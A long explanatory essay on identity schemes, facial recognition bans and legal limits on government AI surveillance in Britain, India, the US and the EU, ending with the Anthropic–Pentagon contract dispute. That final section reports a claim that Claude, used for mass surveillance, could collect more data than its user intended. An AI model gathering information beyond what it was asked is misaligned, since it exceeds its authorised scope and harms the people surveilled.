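Britain had compulsory identity cards in both world wars. The government kept the second set for seven years after the war and abolished it in 1952, after complaints that police were demanding cards for ordinary law enforcement, according to the Institute for Government's *Digital ID cards*.

Tony Blair's Labour government brought back identity cards with the Identity Cards Act 2006. The act created a National Identity Register for fingerprints, photographs and personal details, and by May 2010 about 15,000 people had cards. Both parties in the new coalition had promised to scrap the scheme. Parliament repealed the act that December, and the cards became invalid on 22 January 2011. Weeks later, officials wiped and shredded around 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes, according to *ID card database destroyed*. Decommissioning cost £375,000, and ending or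 changing the contracts cost another £2.25 million, according to *Cancellation of the ID card scheme*.

After the repeal, foreign residents still had to carry biometric permits, and they have since moved to a digital immigration status. The repealing act, UK Parliament's *Identity Documents Act 2010* (2010), also kept some of the 2006 act's data-sharing powers.

In September 2025 another Labour prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced a digital identity that everyone would need to prove their right to work. Global Government Forum's *MPs urge UK government to rebuild trust following digital ID launch ‘fiasco’* reports that nearly three million people signed a petition against it and that the government dropped the compulsory part in January 2026. The government consulted on a voluntary version in March and announced a bill in May. Andy Burnham, who had been a junior minister responsible for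 identity cards in the 2000s, replaced Starmer in July and cancelled the scheme. Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026) reported the decision two days before he took office.

Shredding the records of 15,000 people was a small obstacle to a later scheme. Starmer's government would have needed a new statute, but it did not need to rebuild the register. It planned to use the database behind GOV.UK One Login, a system for signing in to government services, as PoliticsHome explained before the cancellation. The state had also kept collecting photographs of faces through passports, which about 45.7 million residents held in 2021, according to the National Audit Office's *Managing digital identity* (2026). Police have run facial recognition searches on passport photographs.

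Politics was a larger reason the ID plan failed. Dunlop and Rutter, in *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, say the plan was secretive, uncosted and "pretty much dead on arrival". They expect One Login, the government's digital wallet for documents, and digital right-to-work checks to continue. A future government that wanted a national identity system would have more of the parts already in place than Blair did.

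### Puttaswamy and the right to privacy in India

Aadhaar is a 12-digit number that the Indian government links to a person's photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans. At a ration shop, for example, a woman gives her number and puts a finger on a reader. The reader sends the print to a central database, which returns yes or no. If the answer is yes, the shopkeeper hands over her subsidised rice.

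The Congress-led government set up the authority that runs Aadhaar in 2009 by executive order, not statute. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the scheme in 2012. The Supreme Court ordered in 2013 that nobody should suffer for lacking an Aadhaar number, and in 2015 it restricted the scheme to a few welfare programmes. Officials kept demanding numbers for other purposes. Narendra Modi had criticised Aadhaar in opposition, but his government expanded it after he became prime minister in 2014.

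In 2015 the government's lawyers argued that India's constitution contained no right to privacy, relying on rulings from 1954 and 1962. In August 2017 nine judges held unanimously that privacy is a fundamental right, mainly as part of the right to life and personal liberty. In the leading opinion, Justice D. Y. Chandrachud wrote that the state could interfere with privacy only under a law, for a legitimate aim and by proportionate means. He also rejected a 1976 ruling, which his father had joined, that had stopped prisoners from enforcing their right to liberty during Indira Gandhi's state of emergency.

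### The Aadhaar judgment and what followed

By then Parliament had passed the Aadhaar Act 2016. The government lacked a majority in the upper house, but it had labelled the act a money bill, which that house could not block. In September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld most of the act by four votes to one. Chandrachud dissented, calling the use of a money bill a fraud on the constitution.

| Use of Aadhaar | The 2018 judgment | Later law and rules |
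|---|---|---|
| Welfare from central funds | Government may require it | Unchanged |
| Income tax | Government may require it | Unchanged |
| Bank accounts and mobile phones | Government may not require it | A 2019 act lets banks and phone companies offer it as one option |
| Other private companies | Struck down the clause that let them use it | Since January 2025 companies can apply for approval |
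| Disclosure for national security | A more senior official must decide, preferably with a judge | The 2019 act requires a more senior official but no judge |
| The authority's logs of identity checks | Six months, not five years | 2021 regulations adopt six months |

In March 2019, about five months after the judgment, the government issued an emergency decree letting banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again, and Parliament confirmed the change that July. Its defenders could reasonably say that it met the court's objection to compulsion, because customers could now choose another form of identification. But the majority had also feared that companies would exploit biometric data commercially, and a customer's consent does not remove that danger.

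In 2020 the government allowed public bodies to use Aadhaar checks for purposes such as "good governance". In 2025 it opened the process to private firms in general and added the purpose of promoting residents' "ease of living". Companies need government approval and the customer's consent, so the rules are stricter than in 2016, but almost any business, including a hotel chain or an online shop, could plausibly claim to serve that purpose.

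India's general privacy law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023, so far adds little protection against the state. It lets the government exempt its own agencies on security grounds, and most of its duties do not apply until 2027. In 2022 India's Parliament let police take fingerprints and iris scans from almost anyone they arrest and keep them for 75 years. Police must normally destroy the records of anyone who is acquitted and has no earlier conviction, which brings the law closer to *S. and Marper*.

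#### The welfare argument

The government's case for Aadhaar is strong in principle. Many poor Indians had no reliable proof of identity, and corrupt officials and shopkeepers collected rations in the names of people who had died or never existed. Fingerprint checks make this fraud harder because fingerprints are hard to invent. The government says that paying benefits directly to verified people has saved about 3.5 trillion rupees in total.

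Critics such as the economists Jean Drèze and Reetika Khera reply that much of the theft came instead from shopkeepers giving real customers less than they were due, for example by taking a fingerprint for 35 kilograms of grain and handing over 30. They also argue that the savings figures include benefits that real people lost. Manual labourers' fingerprints wear away, and in 2018 the head of the Aadhaar authority told the Supreme Court that about 12% of checks for government services failed.

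The best evidence comes from Jharkhand, a poor eastern state, where the economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a randomised rollout that covered 15 million people. Requiring fingerprints did not by itself reduce theft, and it cut the benefits of people who had not linked an identity number by about 10%. When the state later used the records to decide how much grain to send to each shop, theft fell a lot, but so did the amount that real beneficiaries received.

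Security has improved in one respect. After early data breaches, the authority introduced temporary tokens that people can give instead of their permanent number, according to the National Audit Office.

### Deletion, repeal and judicial conditions

Deletion has the best record of the three, but the comparison overstates how well it works. The coalition that destroyed the DNA records and the identity register wanted to be rid of them, whereas Modi's government wanted more uses for Aadhaar. Governments that agree to destroy data are probably also less likely to ask for it back, so deletion can reflect a government's commitment to a limit as much as it strengthens that commitment.

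Deleting the data still makes a practical difference. A home secretary who wanted innocent people's DNA again could change the law with a bare majority, but the police would have to arrest those people a second time to collect it. India's government needed only a decree to restore banks' access to Aadhaar, because people's fingerprints were already on file. When a rule permits a database but forbids some of its uses, officials can restore those uses by changing the rule, without collecting the data again.

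Repealing an identity scheme is a weaker limit than deleting its data when the state can collect the same information for another purpose, as Britain did with passports. But repeal does force a later government to argue for the scheme in public, as Starmer did, unsuccessfully.

The effect of judicial conditions depends on what the judges order. *S. and Marper*, on DNA, and the High Court's 2012 ruling on custody photographs applied the same right to similar facts, but only *S. and Marper* led to a statute with deadlines, a commissioner and a programme of deletion. The High Court gave the police time to write a new policy and set no date for destroying the photographs. Chandrachud's dissent in the Aadhaar case would have given phone companies two weeks to delete the data they had already collected.

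## Bans on police facial recognition in the United States and the European Union

British police had been searching custody photographs with facial recognition for more than a decade before the government promised a law on the technology in November 2026. San Francisco, by contrast, banned its police from using facial recognition in 2019. Other American cities followed, and since February 2025 the European Union has banned police from scanning faces live in public places, with exceptions. The best-known city bans are still in force, but they bind only each city's own officials, and police in some of these cities have had others run face searches for them. Governments in the EU have begun to pass laws that use the exceptions.

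### How a face search works

Facial recognition software finds a face in an image and turns it into a template, a list of numbers describing the face. Developers train the software so that two pictures of the same person produce similar templates. To identify a stranger, the software compares the stranger's template with those in a database and scores each pair for similarity. A pair that scores above a set threshold counts as a match. If the police lower the threshold, they will find more of the people they want but also flag more innocent people.

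In live scanning, cameras capture everyone who walks past, and software checks each face against a watchlist within seconds. In a retrospective search, an officer compares a face from an earlier image with stored photographs.

Even very accurate software can produce mostly false alerts in a crowd. Suppose police scan 100,000 people outside a stadium against a watchlist of 1,000, and the software wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons. Its 100 million comparisons would produce about 100 false alerts. If ten people on the list are in the crowd and the software spots nine of them, about 92% of the alerts are wrong. When South Wales Police scanned the crowds around the Champions League final in Cardiff in June 2017, 2,297 of the 2,470 alerts, or 93%, were false by the force's own figures.

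Retrospective searches fail differently because the software often returns the closest faces it can find, and in a database of millions the closest may belong to an innocent lookalike. A detective, or a witness who sees the photograph in a line-up, can then mistake the lookalike for the culprit.

### American bans since 2019

San Francisco was the first major American city to ban government use of facial recognition, over concerns about privacy, civil liberties and accuracy, according to the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026). The city had to amend its ban within months because employees' iPhones used facial recognition to unlock. Ban the Scan's campaign page, *Stop Facial Recognition Surveillance in NYC & New York State*, cites San Francisco and three cities that later passed bans as models for New York.

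| Place | Original limit | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Ban on use by city agencies, 2019 | In force |
| Boston | Ban on use by city agencies, 2020 | In force |
| Portland, Oregon | Ban on use by city agencies, and by businesses in places open to the public, 2020 | In force |
| Minneapolis | Ban on use by city agencies, 2021 | In force |
| New Orleans | Ban on police use, 2020 | Council allowed searches for 39 violent crimes in 2022 |
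| Virginia | Ban on use by local police without the legislature's approval, 2021 | Legislature approved many uses in 2022 |
| California | Three-year ban on use with police body cameras, from 2020 | Expired at the start of 2023 |

New Orleans adopted its ban after the police admitted that they had hidden their use of facial recognition from the city council for years (EPIC, 2022). Nineteen months later, the council voted four to two to partly reverse it. The new ordinance let police use the software with a judge's approval, according to Insurance Journal's *New Orleans Mayor OKs Facial Recognition Use for Cops* (2022). The mayor had pushed for the change, and killings had reached numbers last seen in the mid-2000s, after Hurricane Katrina (Insurance Journal, 2022). *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022), published by the Security Industry Association, a trade group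 whose members sell such systems, presented the reversal as part of a national trend.

Virginia's reversal was quicker. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* describes the new rules as mostly "subjective guidelines that allow for broad police use". This description is a little harsh, because the 2022 law also bars police from tracking people in public in real time or using a match as grounds for a warrant.

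California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras had a sunset clause, so its supporters had to pass a new law to keep it. When the ban expired, they could not agree on a replacement. According to Biometric Update's *The politics of facial recognition in the US still swings like pendulum*, the legislator Phil Ting, who had worked with the ACLU on the original ban, proposed a bill to allow the technology but regulate it. The ACLU backed a rival bill that would have extended the ban to 2034.

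The technology remained regulated after these reversals. In May 2021, at least seven states and nearly two dozen cities limited government use of it, according to The Star's *US states push back against use of facial recognition by police* (2021). The Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades to address the spread of facial recognition* now counts 15 states that restrict or ban police use. Most of the newer state laws set conditions on use. For example, Montana requires a warrant, and Maryland limits searches to serious crimes. Congress has passed no restrictions. A bill that would ban federal use and withhold some grants from states without their own bans was reintroduced in September 2026, according to *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced* (Mills, 2026). It will lapse when the new Congress meets in January unless someone introduces it again.

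### Searches by other agencies and private cameras

Police in a city that bans facial recognition can ask an agency elsewhere to run a search for them. The Markup's *Police say they can use facial recognition despite bans* (2021) reviewed 17 local bans and found that police could still get access to the technology. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in Austin, Texas, had received results from at least 13 searches by outside agencies, and that San Francisco police had requested at least five since their city's ban, none of which produced a match. San Francisco's ordinance forbids officers to request such searches, and the department acknowledged that its requests broke the rules, but the city imposed no penalty.

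New Orleans has the best-documented case. *Project Dystopia* (Agaro, 2025) reports that a former police officer runs Project NOLA, a non-profit with more than 200 facial recognition cameras on homes and businesses. When a camera spotted someone on the watchlist, the system sent a live alert to city police officers. The 2022 ordinance permitted searches in specific violent crime cases and forbade using the technology as a "surveillance tool". The ACLU, drawing on a May 2025 Washington Post investigation, notes that the police kept the arrangement secret for two years and that it played a role in dozens of arrests. The police did not tell the people they arrested about it.

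Politico found that the officers made only 19 requests for searches through the lawful route in about the first year under the 2022 ordinance, which led to one arrest. The conditions the council set when it lifted the ban restrained the official system, but officers got far more from a private one.

The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in spring 2025, and the council then considered an ordinance to allow them. Passing it would have been another case of legalising a breach after the press exposed it. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that the ordinance's sponsor, who was running for mayor, withdrew it for the time being and said that its effects needed further study. Project NOLA's founder told Michigan Public (2025) that his group passes on detailed evidence about armed drug dealers. Police would presumably welcome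 such evidence from any source, and the existing ordinance did not stop them from taking it. It only barred them from relying on a private live face-scanning system to get it.

### Face scanning by immigration agents

City bans do not bind federal officers. Immigration agents carry Mobile Fortify, a phone app that photographs a person's face and searches government databases for a match. The databases contain more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026), and agents have used the app on American protesters as well as on people they suspect of being in the country illegally. In January 2026 the New York Times reported that agents were using the app in Minneapolis, where the city bars its own police from using facial recognition.

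Illinois and Chicago sued over the app that month, alleging that agents had used it more than 100,000 times. Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere* explains that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had previously used facial recognition only at ports of entry and in investigations of child sexual exploitation. According to an internal document obtained by the news site 404 Media, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps their images for 15 years even if they are citizens. The Department of Homeland Security says it strictly limits access and use. The airport system, by contrast, went through years of privacy review and let citizens opt out, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. Illinois and Chicago argue that the government abandoned those safeguards when it began using the technology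 on the streets.

In November 2025 the border agency also offered an app to state and local police. According to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), the app shows an officer an instruction either to release the person or to call ICE, but not who the person is. It is unclear whether any force has used it, and Google's app store no longer carries it. A local officer with such an app could start a federal face search without his city buying any software, so a ban that covers only what a city owns would not stop him.

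### Solved crimes and wrongful arrests

Face searches have produced the first lead in some murder and trafficking cases. A 2024 study of 268 American cities by criminologists at Georgia State University found that violent crime, including murder, fell more where police had adopted the technology. This supports the case for police use, but forces that buy new software often make other changes at the same time, which may account for some of the difference. Killings in New Orleans have dropped sharply since the city reversed its ban in 2022. They have also dropped in Boston and San Francisco, which kept their bans, so the reversal probably explains little of the fall.

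The known errors in police face searches are few but serious. In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches, and held him for about 30 hours, after software matched a blurred image of the thief to his old driving licence photograph. By April 2026 the ACLU had counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States, most of them of Black people. It filed two more lawsuits this year, over arrests in Maryland and Florida. The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because defendants often never learn that a face search led police to them. Nobody can calculate an error rate, because most forces do not publish how many searches they run.

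In most of these cases, officers treated a match as stronger evidence than it was. Williams's 2024 settlement with Detroit bars police there from arresting someone on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up, and a federal court can enforce the terms for four years. Detroit has never banned facial recognition, but its rules on arrests are now stricter than those in many places that restrict searches.

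### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation from 2024 that bans a few uses of artificial intelligence and sets conditions for others. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text as amended in July 2026. Article 5 forbids police to identify people live and at a distance by their faces or other bodily traits in places open to the public, unless this is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

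- Searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- Preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack
- Finding or identifying someone suspected of a crime on a list that includes murder, rape and drug trafficking, if the country punishes it with a maximum of at least four years in prison

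The European Commission's non-binding guidelines add that police may not use live scanning to identify a shoplifter, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

None of the exceptions applies automatically. Police who expect a murder suspect to pass through a railway station, for example, can scan for him only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They then need permission from a court or an independent authority, which must limit the scan to a particular time, place and set of people. In an emergency they can start at once and apply within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop and delete all the data and results. Even if the software finds the suspect, no official may take a decision that harms him legally based on its output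 alone.

The terrorism exception resembles the wording France has used to renew general data retention every year. It should be harder to stretch, because a judge must approve each use and limit it to certain places, whereas a retention order covers the whole country. A government could still request a new authorisation for the same station every month.

#### Searching stored images

The rules for retrospective searches are much looser. An officer who searches recordings for a known suspect needs authorisation from a court or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours. Officers don't need authorisation to identify an unknown suspect for the first time from facts directly linked to the crime. This exempts the most common search, in which a detective has a picture of a thief and wants a name. Retrospective searches are also not limited to a list of serious crimes. The act does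 forbid untargeted searches with no link to an offence, the threat of an offence or a missing person.

The effect of the EU AI Act's ban on real-time biometric identification depends heavily on the distinction between live and later searches, because a city's cameras record the same crowd whether police scan it on the day or afterwards. The distinction matters because live scanning lets police stop a person on the spot and later searches do not. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) asks in its subtitle whether the ban is "much ado about nothing", which goes too far. Still, someone who attends a protest may fear a police visit the following week as much as being stopped at the protest.

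Police were due to follow the rules on retrospective searches from August 2026. The July amendments, called the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Until then, retrospective searches fall under older EU data protection rules, which allow police to process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The amendments left the ban on live scanning unchanged and added bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent or depict child abuse.

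### Sweden and Germany

Police can use an exception to the AI Act's ban only if a national law allows it, so the ban has no exceptions in a country whose parliament passes no such law. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* urges campaigners to take advantage of this requirement and notes that countries may also pass stricter rules than the EU's.

Sweden's parliament, by contrast, authorised police to use live facial recognition in 2026 to find kidnapping and trafficking victims, to prevent imminent serious violence, and to find people reasonably suspected of serious crimes, according to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition* gave 1 July as the expected starting date. These permitted uses closely follow the EU's exceptions, which therefore seem to have served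 as a model for new powers, much as the Constitutional Court's rulings have for German legislators. The exceptions also kept the Swedish law narrower than it might otherwise have been.

The German state of Hesse began live scanning around Frankfurt's main railway station in summer 2025. The civil rights organisation Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF) and a support centre for sex workers sued that December. In *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center*, GFF objects that the cameras collect data on everyone in view, including people on their way to the centre for help. In its statement of claim, *Klagebegruendung an das Verwaltungsgericht Frankfurt am Main* (2026), it argues that Hesse's law lacks the detailed rules on human oversight and reporting that Article 5 requires, and that the law's emergency power is too loose. In July 2026, a Bundestag committee added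 real-time biometric detection to a bill on the federal police.

Enforcement of the EU AI Act is behind schedule. Police must report each live use of facial recognition to a national supervisory authority and the data protection authority. By April 2026, only a few EU countries had named the bodies that enforce the act, according to Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026).

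### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

Hungary tested the AI Act within weeks. In March 2025, Viktor Orbán's government pushed three amendments through parliament in 24 hours without public debate, according to EDRi's *Legal analysis FRT in Hungary and AI Act*. From 15 April, police could ban assemblies that depicted or promoted homosexuality, a rule aimed at Budapest Pride. Attending a banned event became a petty offence with a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim, and police could use facial recognition to identify anyone suspected of any petty offence.

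A petty offence falls far below the AI Act's four-year threshold, so live scanning for this purpose would be illegal. Hungary's system compares still images with a national register of photographs, which the government could call a retrospective search. EDRi argues that police can send images during a march and get results almost immediately. The act's definition of real time supports this argument because it includes short delays to prevent evasion. No court has settled the question. If the searches counted as retrospective, the AI Act's rules on such searches would not yet apply.

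The police began banning events that May. Hungary's supreme court overturned one ban five days later, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Budapest Pride went ahead in June despite a police ban and drew a far larger crowd than in earlier years. The police then announced that they would not pursue the participants. But ECNL's *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary* reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the Prides in Budapest and Pécs, and that the authorities opened criminal proceedings against organisers. More than 40 organisations asked the European Commission to investigate. A year later, no challenge to the use of facial recognition had succeeded.

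After Péter Magyar's party defeated Orbán in April 2026, Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 51 on 13 October to remove the provisions on homosexuality from the child protection law (Hürriyet Daily News, *Hungary cuts anti-LGBT legislation*, 2026). The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in April that the law violated EU law (Ellerton, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*, 2026). The vote removes the main legal ground for banning Pride. Press accounts of the vote mention no change to the facial recognition rules, which cover every petty offence. If those rules stay, a later government that found a new reason to ban a protest could use facial recognition on the people who attended.

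### Britain after the Bridges ruling

Britain has neither a ban nor a statute on live facial recognition. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, sued South Wales Police after its cameras scanned him in Cardiff, once near shops and once at a protest outside an arms fair. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the scanning had violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, because the force's policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The court also found that the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased by race or sex, but it rejected the argument that the scanning was disproportionate.

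As after *Malone*, the police could continue once the rules were clearer. National guidance followed in 2022, and live scanning spread. In January 2026 the government announced plans to increase the number of camera vans from 10 to 50.

London's Metropolitan Police scanned more than three million faces with live facial recognition in the year to September 2025 and attributed 962 arrests to it. The arrest figure does not show how many of these people the police would have found anyway. There were ten false alerts, about one for every 300,000 faces. Eight of them concerned Black people, which is worrying, but ten alerts are too few to measure bias. False alerts were far rarer than in Cardiff in 2017, and this matters for how long bans will last. San Francisco justified its ban partly by the technology's errors, and that argument weakens as the software improves. The objection that people should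 be able to walk through a city without the police identifying them does not depend on errors.

The statute that the Home Office promised in November will regulate police facial recognition, for which forces already have vans, contracts and routines. British police first tried live facial recognition in 2016 under their general powers, whereas Swedish police had to wait for a vote in parliament.

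## Legal limits on governments' use of AI for surveillance

Language models can read and summarise almost any text, and many government agencies have started using them without waiting for a specific law, much as British police did with live facial recognition. Most surveillance law restricts how the state obtains information, and few laws restrict how an agency may use AI on information it already has.

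### What AI changes

For most of the twentieth century, surveillance agencies could collect more than they could review, because someone had to listen to each wiretap and open each file. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people in 1989 to watch a country of 16 million, and still relied heavily on unpaid informants.

Suppose an agency lawfully holds a year of records on each of a city's million residents, covering their purchases, journeys, posts and messages. Each resident's file is 30,000 words long. An analyst who reads 250 words a minute needs two hours per file, so reading all of them takes two million hours. If each analyst works 1,600 hours a year, the agency needs 1,250 analysts to finish in a year. At $100,000 per analyst, it pays $125 million.

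A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 30,000 words come to about 40,000 tokens. If the agency pays $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written, and the model writes a 400-token summary of each resident, the cost is 4.2 cents a person, or $42,000 for the city. Under the same assumptions, covering a country of 330 million people would cost about $14 million with the model and $41 billion with the analysts.

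The example leaves out the cost of obtaining and storing the data. Models also make mistakes. If the model wrongly flags 1% of the city's residents, the agency has 10,000 innocent people on its list. Checking their files by hand would take 20,000 hours, or about a year's work for 13 analysts. An agency in a hurry might skip that step. Staff numbers would still limit how many people officers could follow or arrest, but not how many people's records the agency could examine.

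### Rules for collection and rules for analysis

Title III governs the interception of phone calls, and *Chatrie* governs demands for location records. Once an American agency lawfully holds the data, it can usually analyse it freely, on the reasoning that police may reread their own files. Exceptions include the approval rules for FBI searches of Section 702 data. Germany's Constitutional Court went further in 2023 and treated the automated analysis of police files as an intrusion in its own right.

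Existing rules on searches may not fit AI either. In 2018 Congress defined a query of Section 702 data as the use of "one or more terms" to retrieve communications. An agent who types in a woman's email address has made a query. If he instead asks a model to read every message in the database and list the people who seem likely to join a protest, it is unclear whether he has made one query, thousands, or none. The FBI's filtering tool, whose use went uncounted, raised a simpler version of the same problem.

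Under the Pentagon's 1982 regulation, an intelligence agency had "collected" electronic data only after processing it into intelligible form, so data it had received but not yet processed did not count. The department changed the rule in 2016, and data now counts as collected when the agency receives it.

The best constitutional argument for restricting analysis comes from *Carpenter*, in which the Supreme Court reasoned that a long series of location records reveals far more than any single one. A model that combines thousands of routine records about one person has a similar effect. But *Carpenter* concerned records that the police had demanded from a company, and the Court has not extended it to records that the government already holds.

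### Merged government databases

The main American limit on combining government records is the Privacy Act of 1974, which Congress passed after the Watergate scandal. The act forbids an agency to disclose a person's record without their written consent, even to another agency, but it has broad exceptions. An agency may share a record with its own employees who need it for their work, or disclose it for a "routine use" that the agency has announced and that is compatible with its reason for collecting the record. The act protects only citizens and permanent residents.

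In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos" and give officials he designated access to all unclassified agency records. The stated purpose was to find waste and fraud. Comparing records helps with this, because a pension paid to someone who has died may be found only by checking payments against death records. But linked records would also let an official look up a critic's taxes, benefits and immigration history together.

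Unions sued to keep the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting team, out of Social Security records. In April 2025 Judge Ellen Hollander barred the team from most personal data because the government had not shown why it needed everyone's records to look for fraud. The Supreme Court suspended her order that June, with three justices dissenting. In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements to the trial court, acknowledging that DOGE staff had shared data through an unapproved outside server and that one had signed an agreement with a political group that wanted to use voter data to overturn election results.

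A second case concerned a Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. In 2025 the department connected it to Social Security data so that states could check voters' citizenship in bulk. The League of Women Voters challenged the change under the Privacy Act. In November 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan doubted that the change was lawful, but refused to block it at that stage because the plaintiffs had not shown they faced irreparable harm.

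The act's remedies are weak. People can win damages only if an agency broke the law intentionally or wilfully, and the Supreme Court held in 2012 that they must also prove a financial loss. The act lets judges order an agency to correct a record or show it to its subject, but does not expressly let them stop a transfer. Plaintiffs who want a transfer stopped have to rely on a more general statute about unlawful agency action.

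A separate, stricter law protects tax records. In 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked the Internal Revenue Service for the addresses of about 1.28 million people and received about 47,000. One judge had refused to block the agencies' data-sharing agreement. In November, another judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, found that the agencies had probably broken the tax law in carrying it out, and she suspended the sharing. The tax law sets specific conditions, which gave her more to enforce than the Privacy Act's "routine use" provision gives other judges.

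### National security exclusions in AI law

The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on the purpose, it also covers a private contractor working for an intelligence service. An intelligence service that uses software to rank people by how dangerous they seem need not follow the act, but if it lends the software to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation, the act applies to that use.

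The EU's AI Act exempts national security, an exemption governments had failed to win in the data retention cases. The remaining limits on AI used for national security therefore come mainly from national constitutions and the European Convention on Human Rights. Germany's new law on its domestic intelligence service, for example, will have to meet the Constitutional Court's standards but will not be subject to the ban on live face scanning in Article 5 of the AI Act.

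The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, lets states outside Europe join. It requires AI activities to respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. But parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. Security activities must still comply with international human rights law, which bound the parties before they signed.

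### American executive rules and bills

The White House budget office issued the main rules for civilian agencies in April 2025. They apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, assess its effects, monitor it, and give people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and the rules do not cover national security systems. The rules may also not apply to a tool that only suggests whom to investigate, if the agency can argue that an officer made the decision.

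In October 2024 the Biden White House adopted a framework that forbade security agencies from using AI to track people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights. Any later president can withdraw it. By contrast, on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

Congress has not passed a statute on AI surveillance. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the AI Guardrails Act, which would bar the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Like the pending bill on facial recognition, it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

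Some states have set limits. Since January 2026, a Texas law has barred government bodies from using AI to identify people from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without their consent. But the ban applies only where gathering the data would infringe a right that people already have under other law, so it adds little if courts find no such right. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a federal law to override many of them, but he proposed leaving states free to regulate their own governments' use of AI.

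### The Anthropic contract

Where statutes cover little, the most specific limit may be in the contract under which an agency buys a model. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's language model, in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

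The prohibition depended on the Pentagon's willingness to keep its promise. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivering it. A safeguard gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not safe for either use. He told the Pentagon that Claude, if used for mass surveillance, could collect more information about Americans than the user intended.

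Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that the Pentagon had other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause or be designated a supply chain risk, a label that allows the government to exclude a supplier from its systems. He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions.

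Anthropic rejected what the Pentagon called its "best and final" offer (Nolan, 2026, *The Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO a ‘liar’ with a ‘God complex’*). Amodei (2026) noted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. On 3 March, Anthropic became the first American company to receive the formal designation.

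### The court rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled against them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand.

The government's whole written case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Lin noted that Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close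 here". She cancelled the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, other agencies' measures against the company, and the designation under the first statute.

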